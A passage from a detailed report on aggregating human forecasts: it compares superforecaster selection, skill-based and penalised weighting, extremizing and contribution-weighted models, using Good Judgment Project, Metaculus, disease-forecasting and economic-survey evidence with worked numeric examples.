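|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster teams | 139 | Weighted and extremized | 0.078 |
| Superforecaster teams | 139 | Simple average | 0.083 |
| Superforecaster market | 122 | Market price | 0.087 |
| Ordinary teams | 430 | Weighted and extremized | 0.102 |
| Ordinary market | 404 | Market price | 0.108 |
| Ordinary teams | 430 | Simple average | 0.114 |

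The superforecasters' simple average beat every combination of the ordinary participants' forecasts, although the ordinary crowds were more than three times as large. The advantage of about 0.02 was more than four times its standard error. It came entirely from discrimination, meaning that the superforecasters' probabilities differed more between events that happened and events that did not. Both groups were about equally well calibrated.

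Much smaller groups of superforecasters also kept most of the advantage. Atanasov and colleagues drew ten random pairs from the ten superforecaster teams, each pair with 24 to 28 people, and took the simple average of each pair's forecasts. The score rose to at most 0.088 on average. All ten pairs would have beaten the weighted and extremized forecast of all 430 ordinary team members.

Selection does not explain all of this advantage. The project gave superforecasters a title, invited them to workshops and put them in teams together, any of which could have made them better or more diligent. They answered more than 70% of the available questions and made more than five forecasts on each. In the markets, superforecasters who traded alone still beat ordinary traders by 20%, which suggests that teamwork was not the main cause.

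The ordinary crowds were also a weak comparison group, because they had already lost their best members to the superforecaster groups and 62% of their remaining members had joined the project that season. The test therefore compared the best forecasters with everyone else. An organiser deciding whether to drop people needs to know how the best forecasters compare with the whole panel, including the best.

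In the third season, all the superforecasters worked in the same kind of team, whether they had qualified through polls or markets. Those newly promoted from independent polls had an average Brier score of 0.098, and those from markets about 0.096, so ranking in the top 2% of earners was as good a sign of skill as ranking in the top 2% by Brier score. Among ordinary traders, earnings were a less stable guide from season to season. Superforecasters returning for a second year averaged 0.086, perhaps because they had a longer record behind them or because they had already spent a year in the elite teams.

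### The best against the rest on Metaculus

The main evidence against the rule comes from Metaculus, a public forecasting site whose users are mostly unpaid. A Metaculus employee tested the rule on yes-or-no questions, 1,033 of which had at least 50 forecasters. The employee ranked users by their reputation when each question opened, took the top 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30, and combined their forecasts as the site's Community Prediction does, using a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.

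The chosen group never clearly beat the Community Prediction, which used everyone's forecasts. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, it did worse on average. Against the median of everyone else, the results depended on the size of the group and the number of forecasters:

| Users kept | Result against everyone else's median |
|---|---|
| Best 5 | Always worse |
| Best 10 to 20 | Sometimes better on questions with fewer forecasters |
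| Best 30 | Better, except on questions with more than 200 forecasters |

No group beat everyone else on average on questions with more than 200 forecasters. Only 175 questions had at least 200 forecasters and only 27 had at least 600, so the results for the most popular questions are less reliable.

The reputation score did contain information, because groups of the users with the highest reputation did much better than random groups of the same size. But it is a rough measure of skill. When a question resolves, the site compares each user's points on it with other users' points, and reputation is an average of these comparisons. Points depend on when people forecast as well as on how accurate they are, so someone who joins a question late usually earns few points and can lose reputation even with a good forecast. In the test, dropping the users with the lowest reputation made the combined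 forecast slightly worse. Because every new user starts at −0.5, this may have mostly removed newcomers instead of bad forecasters.

Stale forecasts are a second problem. The test scored each combined forecast over the whole life of the question. A crowd of 300 keeps producing new forecasts, while five good forecasters may each have answered once, months ago. Suppose five experts forecast 0.3, the true probability, when a question opens and never update, while the crowd says 0.4. Halfway through, news raises the true probability to 0.9, and the crowd moves to 0.85. Over the life of the question, the experts' squared distance from the true probability averages 0.18 and the crowd's averages 0.006, although the experts were closer on the day they forecast.

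The weighting by recency does not fix this because it depends on the order of the forecasts, not their dates, so the newest forecast in a group of five counts as recent even if it is half a year old. The employee who ran the test suspected that old forecasts explained a sizable part of the result but had not measured how much. The test is therefore good evidence against picking a few users from an open site and leaving their old forecasts in place, but weaker evidence about a panel that answers on the same day or has to update regularly.

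Track records were still useful for weighting forecasters. The site's own algorithm, which gives more weight to users with better past performance and then extremizes the combined forecast, beat both the chosen groups and the Community Prediction in most comparisons.

### Keeping ten or twenty of thirty

The test in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* largely avoids stale forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues used only the first thirty forecasts on each Good Judgment Project question from seasons 2 to 4, provided that all thirty arrived within two weeks of the question opening. Every forecaster had at least five scored questions from the previous season and had explained at least five forecasts in the current one. The researchers ranked the forecasts by one indicator at a time and compared the mean and median of the top ten or twenty with those of all thirty.

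The clearest gains came from ranking people by forecaster traits, especially their accuracy in the previous season and the average quality of their explanations. Ranking by traits of a single forecast, such as the quality of its explanation, helped little. This is surprising because the quality of a forecast's explanation correlated at 0.16 with performance against the running median, slightly higher than the forecaster's past accuracy did.

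This is probably because poor explanations mostly identify the worst forecasts, and removing those helps the mean more than the median. The median of all thirty was generally more accurate than their mean, and fewer selection rules improved significantly on the median than on the mean. An organiser who uses the mean and sees a gain from dropping people could therefore get part of that gain by taking the median of everyone's forecasts instead.

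The figures for explanation quality also slightly overstate how well the method would work in practice. The researchers averaged the quality of each person's explanations over the whole current season, including those written after the question being forecast, but an organiser would have only the earlier ones. The ranking by past accuracy avoids this problem because it used only the previous season.

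Requiring forecasters to have at least five scored questions and five explained forecasts before they could be ranked generally made the combined forecasts more accurate than admitting people with no record. Raising both minimums to ten changed little.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the crowd that each test compared with the select forecasters. The superforecasters competed with a crowd that did not include them. On Metaculus, the best thirty users could beat a crowd made up of everyone else, but they never clearly beat the full crowd, which their own forecasts had strengthened. In the Good Judgment data, the superforecasters' advantage over the ordinary teams was 27% when both sides used a simple average and 23% when both used weights and extremizing, so a stronger method of combining forecasts did not remove it. It is unknown how much smaller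 the advantage would be against a crowd that included the superforecasters.

The share of forecasters kept also matters. If skill follows a normal distribution, the top 2% of a large population are on average 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. The best thirty of fifty are only about 0.6 better, so averaging only their forecasts can hardly do much better or worse than averaging the full panel's. The Good Judgment Project could be so selective because it had 1,000 to 3,000 forecasters, seasons of 100 to 150 questions and incentives for people to answer many of them. Two percent of a panel of thirty analysts is less than one person, and if the panel is cut to ten, some of those ten will be close to average.

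By itself, a larger pool should favour the top-k rule. In the formula with a correlation of 0.3, going from 50 to 200 people lowers the error of the simple average only from 0.0314 to 0.0304, while the best five of 200 should be better than the best five of 50. On Metaculus, however, the chosen groups did worse against the crowd as the number of forecasters grew. Fresher forecasts in busy crowds could explain this, and so could errors that are less correlated on a public site than among economists who read the same reports. With a correlation of 0.1, the best five of 200 would need a v about 63% below average to beat the simple average, compared with 31% at a correlation of 0.3.

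The tests also differed widely in how many forecasters they kept. The successful superforecaster crowds had at least 24 members, while on Metaculus the best five were the least successful group. Five may be enough for estimates of quantities, but the results with probabilities support keeping ten or more, especially when track records are short. The organiser should fix the number in advance, because choosing whichever size did best in the past tends to produce groups of two or three.

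The group must also be large enough to allow for members who skip questions. Atanasov and colleagues suggest having at least five to ten forecasters available for each question, and they think about 20 engaged people could cover 100 questions over nine months. Even the superforecasters skipped nearly 30% of questions. If members answer independently and each has a 70% chance of answering, a group of seven will produce at least five forecasts on only about 65% of questions, and a group of ten on about 95%. When someone in the top group is missing, the organiser can use the next person in the ranking, as Mannes and colleagues did when economists skipped a survey.

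## Giving better forecasters more weight

A top-k rule with k = 10 gives the tenth-best forecaster as much influence as the best and the eleventh none. Skill weighting keeps everyone, or nearly everyone, in the combined forecast but gives more weight to people with better skill scores. The organiser has to decide how steeply weight should rise with skill, and if it rises too steeply, the weights do more harm than good.

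### Turning scores into weights

The most direct method sets each person's weight to their score divided by the sum of everyone's scores. This requires positive scores, but standardized scores are negative for anyone below average. One solution is to subtract each person's average Brier score from 1, so a Brier score of 0.10 becomes an accuracy of 0.90.

Weights proportional to accuracy are almost equal, because someone who always says 0.5 already has an accuracy of 0.75. To spread them out, the organiser can raise each accuracy to a power a:

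weight = accuracyᵃ / sum of everyone's accuracyᵃ.

If a is 0, all the weights are equal. As a grows, more of the weight goes to the person with the best record. A rank-based rule ignores the size of the gaps between forecasters' scores. In a panel of five, the best forecaster gets five points, the next gets four, and so on down to one, and each person's weight is their share of the fifteen points. A single extreme score can't distort these weights much, but a trivial gap between two people counts as much as a large one.

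Suppose five people have average Brier scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 on the same resolved questions, and on a new question they forecast 0.8, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Combined forecast | Effective number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 5.0 |
| Top two only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 2.0 |
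| Proportional to accuracy | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 5.0 |
| Rank-based | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 4.1 |
| Accuracy to the power 10 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 3.9 |
| Half equal, half rank-based | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 4.7 |

The effective number of people is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. If everyone's errors were independent and equally large, the weighted average would be as accurate as a simple average of that many people's forecasts. Keeping only the top two reduces the effective number by three fifths, while the rank-based weights reduce it by less than a fifth.

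If the event happens, the top two have the best Brier score, 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the half-and-half mix and 0.19 for equal weights. If it doesn't happen, they have the worst, 0.49, compared with 0.36 for the mix and 0.31 for equal weights. When someone skips a question, the organiser divides the remaining weights by their sum so that they again add up to 1.

### Mixing in equal weights

The last row of the table comes from a general formula:

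final weight = (1 − m)/N + m × skill weight,

where N is the number of people and m is the share of trust that the organiser puts in the skill weights. When m is one half, the combined forecast lies exactly midway between the simple average and the skill-weighted average.

Averaging equal weights with skill weights captures most of the possible gain and is less sensitive to estimation error. For the two forecasters discussed earlier, with error variances of 0.04 and 0.05, the ideal weight on the better one is 0.556. A weight of 0.528, halfway between equal and ideal, brings three quarters of the possible gain, because the extra error grows with the square of the distance from the ideal weight. Averaging also halves the effect of any mistake in the estimated weight. If that estimate is right on average but has a standard deviation of 0.056, full skill weights do no better than equal ones,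 while the average of the two still keeps half of the possible gain. The average beats equal weights until the standard deviation reaches about 0.096, so it needs roughly a third as many resolved questions as full skill weights to match equal weighting.

The best value of m is d²/(d² + s²), where d is the distance between the equal and ideal weights and s is the standard deviation of the estimated weights. An organiser never knows d, but s is large when the track record is short, so m should then be close to zero, keeping the weights nearly equal.

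### The tournament recipe

The best-known weighting scheme came out of the Good Judgment Project. In *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellors and colleagues), more than 2,000 people made political forecasts under four different arrangements, and teams and prediction markets both beat averages of individual forecasts. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and others, 2017) reports a larger experiment, covering 261 events over two seasons. Market prices again beat the simple mean of polls. Polls of teams beat the market only when the researchers favoured recent forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result, in practice by extremizing it.

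Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, applied the same recipe to outbreaks. Over 15 months, 562 volunteers forecast 61 questions about 19 diseases, such as how many countries would report cases by a certain date. Slightly over half were public-health professionals. Their algorithm had four steps:

1. Give more weight to people who update often and have a better record of accuracy.
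2. Keep only the 30% of forecasts that are most recent.
3. Take the weighted average of those.
4. Extremize it.

Suppose ten people have answered a question. Seven forecast before some relevant news, and their forecasts average 0.50. The other three forecast after it, at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, and have weights of 3, 2 and 1 based on their track records. The simple average of all ten forecasts is 0.56. Averaging only the newest three raises it to 0.70. Weighting those three by track record makes the smallest difference, raising it to 0.72, and extremizing by a factor of 1.5 then raises it to 0.80.

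The Good Judgment Project did not use one fixed set of numbers. Before its fourth season, the researchers chose the settings that would have minimised error in the first three, separately for ordinary teams and superforecaster teams. Atanasov and colleagues give these settings for the version that averages probabilities:

| Setting | Ordinary teams | Superforecaster teams |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts kept, newest first | 20% | 73% |
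| Weight of the most accurate person relative to the median person | About 16 times | About 13 times |
| Extremizing factor | 1.5 | 1.32 |

The weights also depended on updating, time spent on the platform and scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, but these mattered much less than accuracy. The settings for superforecasters are milder throughout, probably because superforecasters updated more often and differed less in skill.

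A ratio of 16 to 1 is far steeper than any in the five-person table. To give A 16 times the weight of C, the middle forecaster, the organiser would have to raise accuracy to a power of about 49. A would then have 71% of the weight and B 24%, which is close to relying on the apparent best forecaster alone. The same ratio is less risky in a crowd of 430, where dozens of people can have high weights at once, but an organiser with a small panel should not copy it.

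### What each ingredient contributes

In the disease study, Sell and colleagues compared the forecast at each stage of the recipe, using the 54 questions that opened after all the experienced forecasters had been invited. The scores below are halved from the 0 to 2 scale. Most questions had several ordered answers, such as ranges of case counts, and the score also took account of how far off a forecast was.

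| Forecast | Brier score | Participants who did better |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.233 | About half |
| Simple average of everyone | 0.166 | 6 |
| Simple average of the newest 30% | 0.138 | 3 |
| Full recipe | 0.123 | 0 |

Dropping old forecasts cut the error by 17%, and the weights and extremizing together cut it by another 11%. Nearly two thirds of the total gain therefore came from a step that does not use track records, though it indirectly favours active people, since somebody who updates every week will usually be among the newest 30%. The study did not separate weighting from extremizing, so weighting alone could account for anywhere from none to most of that 11%.

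In the Good Judgment Project's fourth season, the full recipe reduced the simple average's Brier score by 11% for ordinary teams and 6% for superforecasters. Extremizing may account for much of this. When Atanasov and colleagues extremized the prices in the superforecasters' prediction market by 1.32, the factor they had used for the superforecasters' polls, the Brier score fell from 0.087 to 0.081. The organiser did not weight individuals to get this 7% gain, although traders who bet more do have more influence on a price. The best factor in hindsight, 1.75, lowered the score only to 0.079.

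Extremizing also needs less data than weighting, because one parameter for the whole crowd is much easier to estimate than a weight for every member. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) proposed a formula whose single parameter sets how far to extremize the average of the log-odds, and tested it on forecasts by more than 1,300 people. With only one parameter to estimate, the risk of overfitting, meaning fitting chance patterns in past data, is small.

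Choosing a weighting method after seeing the results can also make it look better than it is. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* discusses All Surveys Logit, a Good Judgment Project method that weights recent forecasts by accuracy, expertise and test scores and then extremizes the combined forecast. Researchers chose it for a comparison after the results were in. With dozens of versions to choose from, one will do well partly by luck.

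The effect of weighting by track record is also hard to isolate on Metaculus. The site's own algorithm, the Metaculus Prediction, both weights users by track record and extremizes, so its advantage over the site's median in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* is only weak evidence that this weighting helped.

### Bias, information and noise

In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues studied why each method of combining forecasts improves accuracy. They used a model that splits forecasting errors into three sources.

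In the model, an event happens if Z, the sum of all the signals for and against it, is above zero. A forecaster sees some of these signals, mixed with irrelevant ones, and bases a probability on X, the sum of everything they see. Bias is the amount by which X is too high or too low on average. Information is the covariance of X with Z, and noise is the rest of X's variance. Forecasters in the model do not know about their own bias or noise, so they treat everything they see as relevant.

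Suppose Z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and X also has a variance of 1, half information and half noise. A forecaster who sees X = 1 and doesn't allow for the noise reports a probability of 0.92. One who knew about the noise would report 0.72. Averaging forecasts cancels out some of the noise, but it can also lose information. If one person's forecast is far from the rest because they have a good source, averaging shrinks that difference along with the noise.

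Satopää and colleagues applied the model to four years of Good Judgment Project data, using yes-or-no questions that stayed open for at most 180 days. For untrained forecasters, 30 days before an event resolved, the simple average improved on the typical individual's Brier score by about 0.05. Reducing noise improved the score by 0.07, but pulling forecasts towards 0.5 and discarding information worsened it by 0.02.

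They then started from a different average, which converts probabilities to the normal-curve scale before averaging them, and added three modules in every possible combination. One kept only recent forecasts, one weighted the forecasters and one recalibrated the result, shifting it up or down and making it more or less extreme. The weights followed this formula:

weight ∝ accuracyᵘ × updatesᵛ.

Accuracy is 1 minus the person's average Brier score, and updates is the number of times they revised their forecast on the question, divided by the highest count. The exponents u and v are estimated from the data and can take any value from 0 to 1. Newcomers get an accuracy of 0.75, the same as someone who always forecasts 0.5.

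Used alone, each of the three modules (recency, weighting and recalibration) improved on the typical individual mainly by reducing noise. Compared with the unweighted average, weighting also reduced bias a little and added a little information, because it gave more influence to people who were less biased and better informed. But recalibration alone did at least about as well as any combination of two or three modules, except for a slight gain in information from combining them. With all three together, recalibration produced nearly all of the bias reduction and most of the added information, while recency and weighting contributed about equally to the noise reduction. Satopää and colleagues suggest that an organiser might leave out the weights and keep recency and recalibration.

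For superforecasters, the plain average did as well as any more elaborate method except shortly before events resolved. Satopää and colleagues think the superforecasters' remaining disagreements were mostly noise, which a plain average already removes.

This is a fair test of mild weights only. Since u cannot exceed 1, a person with an accuracy of 0.90 can get at most 1.2 times the weight of a newcomer, but someone who made ten updates could get five times the weight of someone who made two. So the weights may have depended much more on activity than on track records, which would explain why they overlapped with the recency module. The result does not rule out a benefit from ratios as high as 16 to 1.

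The test also somewhat favoured all the methods that learn from data, because for each question the researchers estimated the settings and people's accuracy from every other question, including ones that resolved later. An organiser would have only the earlier ones. SAGE weighted its volunteers using only questions that had already resolved, and those weights also brought small gains.

### Penalties that pull weights towards equality

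An organiser can use past data to set how far the weights depart from equality, instead of choosing the mix by hand. The usual tool is a penalised regression, which finds the weights that minimise the sum of past errors and a penalty that grows as the weights become less equal. The weights therefore move away from equality only if doing so reduces the errors by more than it adds to the penalty.

Diebold and Shin, in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, designed a penalty specifically for panels. Their method, the partially egalitarian lasso, chooses the weights that minimise

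past squared error + λ₁ × sum of |wᵢ| + λ₂ × sum of |wᵢ − 1/k|,

where k is the number of people whose weight is not zero. The term with λ₁ pushes weights towards zero, so that some people drop out. The term with λ₂ pushes the survivors towards an equal share.

Penalizing the absolute distance between each weight and a target can make weights exactly equal, not just similar. Suppose the target for one weight is 0.25 and the value that best fits the data is 0.32. If the error is the squared distance from 0.32 and each unit of distance from the target adds 0.2 to the penalty, the best choice is exactly 0.25, because any move toward 0.32 would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error. If the value that best fits the data is 0.45, the best choice is 0.35. The penalty therefore removes small differences between forecasters' weights and shrinks large ones.

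When Diebold and Shin chose the best settings in hindsight, the method discarded the vast majority of forecasters and averaged the rest, as the top-k rule does. They therefore also proposed averaging subsets of forecasters directly, which avoids choosing λ₁ and λ₂. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, these procedures beat the simple average and the median and did about as well as the forecaster who turned out to be best.

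Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2022) extended the idea to forecasts that give a whole distribution, such as the probability that inflation will fall in each of several ranges. Their penalised mixtures of forecasts for the euro zone beat every individual forecaster, including the best in hindsight. Simulations in an earlier version, *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020), show when shrinkage helps. In one simulation, the simple average was hard to beat. Weights without a penalty performed poorly, and shrinking them more improved them until they matched the simple average. In the other, only some of the forecasters were useful. Weights without a penalty beat the simple average but sometimes dropped useful forecasters by mistake. Moderate shrinkage brought those forecasters back and did better than either extreme. Averaging a subset of about ten forecasters also worked well.

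An organiser doesn't know which of these two situations applies to the panel, but a penalty tuned on enough past questions can adapt to either.

### Shrinking towards what traits predict

An organiser who knows something about forecasters besides their track records can shrink their estimated weights towards what those traits predict, rather than towards equal weights. Merkle, Saw and Davis-Stober (2021) proposed this in *Beating the average forecast*, using forecasters' attributes to guide the regularization of their weights.

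The idea is easiest to follow with shrunken skill scores. Take the two forecasters from the earlier example, one 0.60 standard deviations better than average on 5 questions and the other 0.40 better on 40. Shrinking both towards the group average of zero, with k = 7, gave 0.25 and 0.34. Now suppose that the first scored one standard deviation above average on a reasoning test and the second one below, and that the test has a correlation of 0.28 with true skill. On this scale true skill has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the test alone predicts +0.10 for the first person and −0.10 for the second. Shrinking towards these predictions gives

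5/12 × 0.60 + 7/12 × 0.10 = 0.31 for the first, and

40/47 × 0.40 + 7/47 × (−0.10) = 0.33 for the second.

The test makes a difference of 0.06 for the forecaster with the short record and only 0.015 for the one with the long record. Traits therefore matter most for newcomers and matter less as more questions resolve, which matches the finding that tests stopped adding much once people had a record. A panel with steady turnover could benefit from using traits for longer, because it always contains some newcomers.

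In the example, the test changes two scores by less than their existing uncertainty. Using the test to give new members a starting weight is sensible, but an organiser should not expect large gains, since most traits predict accuracy only weakly.

### Adding the forecasts people have just made

A person's current forecast also contains information about its own reliability, because a forecast far from everyone else's may be a mistake. Su and colleagues combine this with past accuracy. In its simplest version, their method chooses weights that minimise

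sum of wᵢ²(xᵢ − x̄)² + λ × sum of (wᵢ − sᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is a person's forecast, x̄ is the panel's mean and sᵢ is the weight that the person's past errors justify. The first part reduces the influence of forecasts far from the mean, and the second keeps the weights close to the historical ones.

Suppose three economists forecast growth of 2.0%, 2.2% and 3.6%, and their weights based on past records are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The simple average is 2.60%, and the average using those weights is 2.84%. If λ is 3, the method gives weights of 0.33, 0.25 and 0.42 and a forecast of 2.73%. The third economist's weight falls because the forecast is an outlier, but it is still the largest because of the economist's good record. If λ is zero, the method ignores the records, and the forecast falls to 2.28%.

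The historical weights sᵢ depend on how large each person's past errors were and how strongly different people's errors are correlated. Fifteen people form 105 pairs, far too many correlations to estimate from a few weeks of data, so Su and colleagues assume that every pair has the same correlation. They choose λ by testing candidate values on past periods, using only data from before each period. Their final forecast is the average of six versions of the method.

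They tested it on forecasts of daily Walmart sales by teams in the M5 competition and on the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to 2025. The table gives typical errors relative to those of a naive forecast of no change, so lower is better.

| Quantity | Simple average | Past errors only | Past errors and current forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart sales, best 5 teams | 0.348 | 0.351 | 0.340 |
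| Walmart sales, best 15 teams | 0.351 | 0.343 | 0.335 |
| Walmart sales, best 50 teams | 0.368 | 0.352 | 0.345 |
| Economic growth, current quarter | 0.600 | 0.623 | 0.566 |
| Change in unemployment, current quarter | 0.814 | 0.963 | 0.751 |
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.761 | 0.797 | 0.715 |
| Economic growth, next quarter | 1.597 | 1.584 | 1.541 |
| Change in unemployment, next quarter | 2.713 | 2.578 | 2.574 |
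| Inflation, next quarter | 1.197 | 1.205 | 1.194 |

The combined method beat the simple average in every row, by between 0.3% and 8%. Weights based on past errors alone helped in the larger Walmart panels, where every team had a complete record over the same 21 days, but did worse than the simple average when forecasting all three economic indicators for the current quarter. The economists joined and left over time, leaving gaps in their records, which Su and colleagues think made past errors a less reliable guide.

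The Walmart data also show that too little shrinkage can produce large errors. A standard regression that set 15 weights from 21 days of data, without requiring them to add up to 1, had an error of 0.935, more than two and a half times that of the simple average. With 20 teams, its error was 2.314.

The gains in the Walmart test come from a single week of sales. Su and colleagues also chose the teams by their final ranking in the competition, which included that week. This probably helped the simple average at least as much as the weighted methods, because it removed the weak teams beforehand. The economic test covers 102 quarters, but the errors vary so much between quarters that gains of a few percent are hard to distinguish from luck.

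Both tests also concern quantities, not probabilities. On a yes-or-no question, the method would give less weight to anyone whose forecast is far from the panel's mean, including a person who rightly says 0.95 when the others are too cautious at 0.6. Extremizing has the opposite effect, moving the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1. An organiser who wanted to use the method for probabilities would have to test on past questions whether the two adjustments cancel each other out.

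## Weighting by what each forecaster adds to the crowd

A skill score measures how accurate a forecaster is, but the rest of the crowd may already know everything that forecaster knows. A contribution score measures the difference in the crowd's accuracy with and without that forecaster. *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2014) bases a weighting method called the contribution-weighted model on these scores.

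### How the scores work

The method has four steps:

1. On each resolved question, score the simple average of everyone's forecasts.
2. Remove one person, average the others and score that average. The person's contribution is the amount by which the crowd scores better with them than without them.
3. Average each person's contributions over the questions they answered.
4. Drop everyone whose average is zero or negative, and weight the others in proportion to their averages.

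Suppose three people forecast 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the event happens. Their simple average is 0.6, with a Brier score of 0.16.

| Forecast removed | Average of the other two | Brier score without this person | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.3025 | +0.1425 |
| 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.2025 | +0.0425 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.0400 | −0.1200 |

If these contributions were also their averages over many questions, the first person would get a weight of 0.77, the second 0.23 and the third 0. If the event had not happened, the contributions would have been −0.1575, −0.0575 and +0.28, so a single question is weak evidence of what each person adds to the crowd.

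A forecaster does not have to be very accurate to contribute. Budescu and Chen's *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of nine people who say 0.2 and a tenth who says 0.7 about an event that happens. The tenth forecast is only moderately good, but it moves the average from 0.2 to 0.25 and improves the crowd's Brier score from 0.64 to 0.5625. Measures based on agreement with peers would rank this person last.

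The algebra shows what the score rewards. Write e for the error of the others' average (the average minus the outcome), f for the person's own error and N for the number of people. Then

contribution = 2e(e − f)/N − (e − f)²/N².

In a large crowd the second term is negligible. The first is positive when the person's error is smaller than the others' or in the opposite direction. Over many questions, a person in a large crowd contributes if

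person's Brier score − crowd's Brier score < mean squared distance between their forecasts.

A forecaster who scores 0.20 when the crowd scores 0.15 therefore still helps if their forecasts typically differ from the crowd's by more than about 0.22.

Because the formula's first term is divided by N, the number of respondents, the same forecast counts about ten times as much on a question with 20 respondents as on one with 200. If forecasters choose their own questions, an organiser can correct this by multiplying each contribution by N.

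The other weakness is that an uninformed forecaster can have a positive average contribution by luck. Suppose the true probability is 0.2 on every question, nine people always say 0.2, and a tenth always says 0.7. The tenth person's contribution is a gain of 0.0775 each time an event happens and a loss of 0.0225 each time one does not. This person has a 32% chance of a positive average contribution after ten questions, and about a 26% chance after 100. As one remedy, Budescu and Chen suggest starting each newcomer with a constant, such as an equal weight, and letting the person's own record gradually replace it.

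### The first test

Budescu and Chen tested the model on a public website, Forecasting ACE, where 1,233 volunteers forecast 104 yes-or-no events in areas such as politics, business and military affairs. They calculated contributions only for the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions. To forecast each event, they based the weights on the other 103 events.

Their scale runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is perfect and someone who always says 0.5 gets 75. For yes-or-no questions, the score equals 100 × (1 − Brier score).

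| Method | People used | Average score | Median score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution weights | 220 | 88.26 | 91.90 | 39.93 |
| Equal weights for everyone with a positive contribution | 220 | 86.46 | 89.55 | 39.52 |
| Simple average of those with ten or more answers | 420 | 83.73 | 87.45 | 41.58 |
| Simple average of everyone | 1,233 | 83.62 | 87.64 | 42.81 |
| Past-score weights, best 220 people | 220 | 80.07 | 89.16 | 9.46 |
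| Past-score weights, all 420 people | 420 | 77.35 | 82.84 | 25.31 |

The contribution weights reduced the Brier score from 0.163 to 0.117, or by 28%. Dropping the people with negative contributions produced about 60% of this gain, and weighting the rest unequally produced the other 40%.

The weights for each event came partly from events that resolved later, which an organiser could not have known. To check whether the method could produce gains by chance, Budescu and Chen replaced everyone's forecasts with random numbers that had the same mean and variance on each event. Contribution weights then scored 81.18, slightly below the simple average's 81.42. The gains with the real forecasts therefore seem to depend on lasting differences between people. Those gains were much smaller under a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Contribution weights scored 87.17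 on it, against 86.18 for the simple average.

Some of the advantage may come from selecting bolder forecasters. If the simple average is too cautious, people who make bolder forecasts in the right direction will have positive contributions. Averaging only those people pushes the combined forecast towards 0 or 1, much as extremizing does. The simple averages in the table are not extremized, so they are a weak baseline.

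### Why past scores did worse

Budescu and Chen give no formula for the past-score weights, saying only that each person's weight depended on their own average score and not on anyone else's. Weights directly proportional to the scores would have been almost equal, so the result would have been close to the simple average. The loss of six points suggests a much steeper rule that gave a few people most of the influence.

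The scores support this. Among the best 220 people, past-score weights had a better median score than the simple average, 89.16 against 87.45. They had a worse mean score because of a few very bad forecasts, the worst of which had a Brier score of about 0.91.

On this website, raw scores were also a poor guide to skill because people chose which events to forecast. Budescu and Chen argue that when nearly everyone is right or nearly everyone is wrong, an individual's score is weak evidence of skill. A person's contribution depends on how they did relative to others on the same question, so easy questions hardly affect it.

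Even a perfect measure of individual accuracy can give bad weights if forecasters' errors are correlated. Suppose A and B each have an error variance of 0.04, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 because they read the same sources. C is less accurate, with an error variance of 0.06, but C's errors are independent of theirs.

| Rule | A | B | C | Error variance of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
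| Ideal weights | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.0225 |
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.0227 |
| In proportion to accuracy (1/variance) | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.0240 |
| In proportion to contribution | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.0353 |
| Most accurate two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.0360 |

The least accurate person should get the most weight. Weighting by accuracy does worse than the simple average, even though the accuracy figures are exactly right. Keeping only the two most accurate people does worse still.

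Contribution scores correctly rank C as the most valuable member, but weights proportional to those scores favor C far too much. The version that keeps only people with positive contributions and weights them equally would keep all three and have an error variance of 0.0227. In a small panel, contribution scores are therefore safer for deciding whom to drop than for setting weights.

Weights based on past scores did better in a later test on Good Judgment Project data. *Good Judgment Project and the Contribution Weighted Model* (Chen, Lakshmikanth and colleagues) found that they beat the simple average in seven of eight groups. These forecasters had each answered at least 20 questions instead of ten, so luck affected their scores less. Other successful weighting schemes also adjusted scores for question difficulty or extremized the combined forecast, which the website test did not do.

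### Forecasting later events

Budescu and Chen then tested the model the way an organiser would use it. They calculated weights from the first 104 events, forecast the next event, and updated the weights each time an event resolved. Over 90 new events, the model scored 87.90 on average against 83.56 for the simple average of forecasts, and it did better on 71 events. They report an improvement of 39%, but by their average scores, the error fell by about 26%.

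| Subject | Events | Simple average | Contribution weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 15 | 85.41 | 92.46 |
| Politics | 49 | 84.26 | 91.13 |
| Policy | 25 | 81.74 | 84.35 |
| Business | 19 | 82.75 | 82.97 |
| Economy | 16 | 83.73 | 78.59 |

(Some events belong to more than one subject, and the weights for each subject came only from events on that subject.)

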